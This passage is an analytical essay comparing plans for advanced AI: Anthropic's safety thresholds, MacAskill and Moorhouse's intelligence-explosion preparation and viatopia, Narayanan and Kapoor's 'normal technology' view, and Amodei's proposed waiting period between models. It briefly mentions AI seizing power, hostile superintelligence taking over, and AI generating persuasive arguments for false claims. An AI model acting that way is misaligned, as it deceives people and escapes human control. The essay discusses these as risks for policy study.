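Anthropic knew far more about dangerous AI in 2026 than in 2023, but it also had more to lose from a strict rule. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, AI-driven research is now the company's core business plan, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. This commercial interest can push in different directions, since news that AI is doubling the pace of research is a warning to safety experts but may also attract investors.

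A simple calculation shows when it is better to wait. Suppose a threshold fixed in 2023 would typically miss the right value by 10 points in either direction. One set in 2026 would miss by only 3, but commercial pressure would also make it b points too lenient. The standard measure of error adds the squares:

- Fixed in 2023: 10² = 100
- Set in 2026: 3² + b² = 9 + b²

Waiting gives the more accurate threshold if b is less than about 9.5. But this comparison treats a lenient mistake as no worse than a strict one. If a lenient threshold could lead to a catastrophe, a much smaller bias would make the early guess safer.

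Outsiders can reduce the bias without giving up the new knowledge. Anthropic's reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. The reviewers can publicly criticise the company's judgement but cannot overrule it. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, governments can outvote a member that opposes a tighter limit. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' arguments for safety are good enough. For now, its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide this for the company's own models.

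## Two plans for advanced AI: Forethought's and Narayanan and Kapoor's

Anthropic's policy covers only its own models. In the spring of 2025, two pairs of researchers published plans for how society as a whole should prepare for much more capable AI. Both pairs accept that nobody can foresee the most important new ideas, but they disagree about how quickly those ideas will arrive, and so about how much needs to be done beforehand.

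### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, begins with a thought experiment in which every discovery, invention and political idea from 1925 to 2025 arrives in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists would discover nuclear fission only about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

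If people's thoughts had sped up too, history would have run the same course, only faster. But people cannot think ten times faster, and elections still come every few years. In another version of the thought experiment, technology changes at its historical speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The experiment can be applied to a concept that was once missing, the harm CFCs do to the ozone layer. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning about it and the Montreal Protocol. At ten times the pace, governments would have had about 16 months to check the theory and negotiate a treaty, but the gas already in the air would still have lasted about a century.

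MacAskill and Moorhouse list the challenges they expect, including AI that seizes power, new weapons, dictators with automated armies, and disputes over the rights of digital minds. They admit that technologies nobody has imagined may outnumber those on the list, and that conceptual advances are "even harder to predict than new technologies". Popper and MacIntyre reached a similar conclusion, but here it matters more in practice, because a legislator who would once have faced one conceptual surprise in ten years might face one every year.

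### Why research might speed up so much

The argument for such a speed-up is that AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally capable models each year as the year before.

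Suppose AI one day does as much research as all human researchers combined, with each group doing 100 units. A year later, humans do 104 units and AI does 2,500, so the total has risen from 200 to 2,604. In a more conservative scenario where AI's contribution grows only fivefold a year, the total still triples in the first year.

Making a century of progress in a decade would take roughly 500 times today's research effort. At 4% a year, research effort grows about 50-fold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes roughly ten times as much effort again. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, which accounts for easy discoveries running out and researchers duplicating one another's work, gives at least 600 times. They raise this to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. If AI's research effort grew fivefold every year for ten years, it would increase about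 ten-million-fold, a thousand times more than that 10,000-fold increase.

That margin is less comfortable than it looks, because extra thinking cannot shorten some kinds of waiting. If half of a research project's time goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed. A tenfold speed-up requires such waiting to take up no more than a tenth of the original time.

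MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields. Drug trials might stay slow while mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology advance quickly, and AI could also design better experiments and reuse old data. The reply is fair, but it makes "a century of progress" depend on how much weight each field gets. It also suggests that new theories could arrive faster than new medicines, so missing concepts would be a more common problem.

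### What people can leave to later AI

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, might seem to make most of this planning pointless. If it is hostile, it will take over no matter what else people have prepared. If it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, they can ask it to solve their other problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Screening drug candidates by hand today achieves little if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But they would start now on any problem that meets one of four conditions:

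- **It arrives early.** A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later.
- **The chance to act closes.** Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and major agreements on space are likely by about 2027. The last one lasted nearly 60 years.
- **Preparation is slow.** Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years.
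- **People will agree only while nobody knows who will win.** Rival countries might promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but the winner would have no reason to make that promise afterwards.

A simple example explains the last condition. Suppose country A has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first and country B has a 20% chance, and the winner takes all the world's new wealth. They could instead agree to split it 80:20 whoever wins. Each country's average share is the same either way, but the first part of a vast fortune is worth more than the last. If the value of a share is its square root, the choices look like this:

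| | Share the wealth | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| A, before anyone wins | √0.8 = 0.89 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| B, before anyone wins | √0.2 = 0.45 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| A, after it has won | 0.89 | 1 |

Both countries gain by signing early, but A would lose by signing after its victory. A would also have to keep the agreement after winning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible.

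The four conditions are useful only for sorting problems that somebody has already named. Nobody in 1930 could have asked whether damage to the ozone layer would arrive before the tools to deal with it. For unnamed problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend improving decisions in general. They want AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, officials who know how to use them, responsible leaders, and more time. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic had difficulty deciding whether its progress had doubled, so people would probably argue about that trigger too.

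### Aiming for a waystation

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a goal for this preparation. A viatopia is "an intermediate state of society" that puts people on course for one of the best possible futures, even if they cannot yet describe that future. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

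MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. A utopian planner designs an ideal society and works toward it, but past utopias tend to appal later generations, and ours probably would too. A piecemeal planner, the kind Popper recommended, solves the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, it does not settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

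Popper's case for small steps also weakens when change is fast. If a policy takes five years to show its side effects, and the world changes as much in that time as it once did in fifty years, what we learn from them may come too late to use.

MacAskill describes a viatopia using an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote about goods that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's equivalents for a society include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, which MacAskill calls "preserving optionality", and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

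### Do these aims stay neutral?

People have to apply the aims using today's concepts, and may get a different answer once those concepts change. So the aims are less neutral than they look, even though none of them specifies the best future.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies create billions of AI systems that act as if they have feelings. If the systems are ordinary software, allowing them keeps options open, because their owners can switch them off at any time. But if people later decide that the systems are conscious and have a right to exist, switching them off will look like killing, and allowing them will have closed off an option that a ban would have kept. Officials cannot tell which policy keeps more options open until they know what the systems are.

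They can still prefer a policy that is easy to reverse under both views. A temporary ban probably qualifies, though it could mean losing years of useful work. This approach helps with a concept that people are already arguing about, but not with one that nobody has thought of yet.

Two of MacAskill's aims also conflict. He wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, but institutions that nobody can overturn are a form of lock-in. Somebody has to decide which options to close for the sake of the others. (As DiGiovanni's critique of longtermism showed, it is also uncertain whether open options do more good than harm.)

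Even wealth stops being useful for some goals if it grows without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. A society that had pursued growth as something useful for any goal would then have far fewer choices about where and how to live.

The principle that "better arguments win" works reasonably well for scientific questions. The stability of CFCs was a reason to think them safe in 1973 and a reason to worry a year later, but chemists could test both ideas in much the same way. Moral questions are harder, because the people who raised the Thames walls could not have learned from an experiment how much saltmarsh was worth.

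People also have to decide who takes part in the debate. Leaving out digital minds is unfair if they are people, but if each copy gets a vote, whoever can make the most copies wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this problem and warn that AI could produce endless skilful arguments for false claims. They suggest that people could come to trust AI advisers with good records on questions people can check, such as forecasts. That seems sensible, but a good record of predicting elections would be little evidence of good judgement about digital minds.

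Viatopia is therefore not neutral, though it commits people to much less than a utopia does. People will be able to correct it most easily if they treat the list as open to revision, as MacAskill does.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

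Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use the products. The last two are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals that tried a newer tool for detecting sepsis found it missed two-thirds of cases. Its developers had tested it using information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look far more accurate than it was.

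Even rapid adoption can have small effects at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories likewise took decades to get the main benefits of electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people cannot foresee later concepts, but conclude that people should not try to plan that far ahead. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore plan for the next stage of AI and expect to see further once it arrives. This is good advice if the stage lasts for decades. If it lasts two years, people will have to start preparing for the following stage before they understand the current one.

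For catastrophic risks, their main strategy is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, including harm nobody expects. They would put most defences where an attack happens instead of inside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for advertising or fraud, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages whoever or whatever wrote them. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of resilience measure in the essay:

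- protecting democratic institutions
- building the technical and policy skills that defences need
- taking steps that help however AI develops
- taking steps that assume people stay in control of AI

The main alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful models. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan call this brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Models that anyone can download are a few months behind the best, and a breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the restrictions. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, by contrast, can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI.

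Resilience is useful against missing concepts because, like extra height on a flood wall, it can work without anyone knowing the cause of the danger. But most defences still protect against a particular kind of harm, and a flood wall does nothing for saltmarsh. Resilience also assumes that society survives long enough to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is a speculative risk, meaning that its probability may be zero and research could settle whether it is. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that people can safely wait for the answer.

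The plan also depends on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires many agencies to work together and legislators to fund them, and that the US government is not good at this. They want to fix ordinary policymaking rather than turn to emergency powers. Fixing it would be worthwhile whatever happens with AI, but there may not be time to finish.

### What the evidence showed by late 2026

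By November 2026 the two plans had come closer on how fast AI itself would improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still expect people and organisations to limit how fast society changes.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This supports one part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, since AI had apparently begun to speed up AI research. But a doubling at one company is much less than a tenfold speed-up across science. Kapoor and colleagues also had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between these tasks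 and others. If the gap lasts, AI may answer existing questions faster than it finds good new ones. Better models could close the gap, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep repeating the tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. This evidence looks more favourable to them, but it does little to distinguish the plans, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the explosion to begin only when AI does about as much research as humans.

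The argument that change will be slow is also weakest inside an AI company, which can use a new model to help build the next one without retraining doctors or waiting for a regulator. Criminals can move quickly too because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational change.

Forecasting offers a more direct test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because these events depend heavily on chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to outperform the best human forecasters. They also want decision-makers to rely on AI forecasts, so their plan would lose one of its main tools if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

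### A wait between models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law to help achieve this. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

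The speed limit is a waiting period after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

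Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much time such waits would gain:

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
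| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Both sets of estimates come from forecasting models by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their similarity is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also stresses that the figures are very uncertain.

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model lets a company do 4 units of research a day and the new one would let it do 5. During a 60-day wait, the company does 240 units instead of 300. The new model can make up the missing 60 units in 12 days, so the wait sets research back by only that long. If the new model would double the pace from 4 to 8, the same wait delays research by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when a new model is a large improvement,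 which is when people most need the time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car approaching a cliff in thick fog at 90 km/h, and the proposal to slowing down to 85. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would probably need an international agreement.

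Sixty to ninety days is also short compared with the time people have needed to form new concepts. The European Parliament took more than six months after ChatGPT's release to back duties for foundation models, even though researchers had already named the category. American engineers began to argue for giving each machine its own motor about ten years after the first factory motor. Molina and Rowland explained the danger of CFCs about a year after Lovelock reported finding a CFC in the air over the Atlantic, but more than forty years after General Motors introduced the chemicals.

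Two or three months may be enough time to notice that something is wrong but not to explain it. It can also be enough time to fix familiar problems. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's training delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The proposed wait restricts only one use of the new model, so people could still form concepts by testing it and using it for other work. Factory owners similarly learned much of what motors could do only after installing them. The agency could make better use of its power to extend the wait if the law named a trigger, such as behaviour that testers cannot explain. But companies would then have a reason not to look for such behaviour, so outside evaluators would have to do the testing.

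### Where the plans agree and conflict

Despite their different forecasts, supporters of both plans could back several actions now:

- **Publish more and let outsiders check it.** Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as points of agreement between the two camps. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest mandatory tests before release.
- **Prepare for biological attacks.** MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and tracking new germs, while Kapoor and Narayanan would screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials.
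- **Remove needless obstacles to useful AI.** MacAskill and Moorhouse want civil servants to have access to the best models, and Kapoor and colleagues want faster ways to test drugs.
- **Spread power widely.** Both plans favour giving many people and organisations access to capable AI.
- **Measure progress early.** Both want warning of a rapid acceleration before it is under way.

They conflict over more drastic measures:

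| Action | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the development of AI | Yes, to give institutions time to react | Mostly unnecessary, because benefits and risks come mainly from how people use AI |
| Help the US and its allies build a strong lead | Yes, if they promise to share the benefits | Central control of AI would worsen the dangers of concentrated power |
| Rely on a model's own values to prevent harm | An important safeguard, for example against people seizing power | Useful, but the main defences should be elsewhere |
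| Plan now for digital minds and settling space | Yes, because early rules may last | No need to look beyond the next stage |

The waiting period is easier to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's plan than most ways of slowing AI are. It would not stop anyone from buying or downloading a model, so it would avoid much of their objection to nonproliferation. Officials would have to inspect what companies do with their own unreleased models, which is more intrusive than ordinary product regulation. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the wait would delay its benefits by only a few months.
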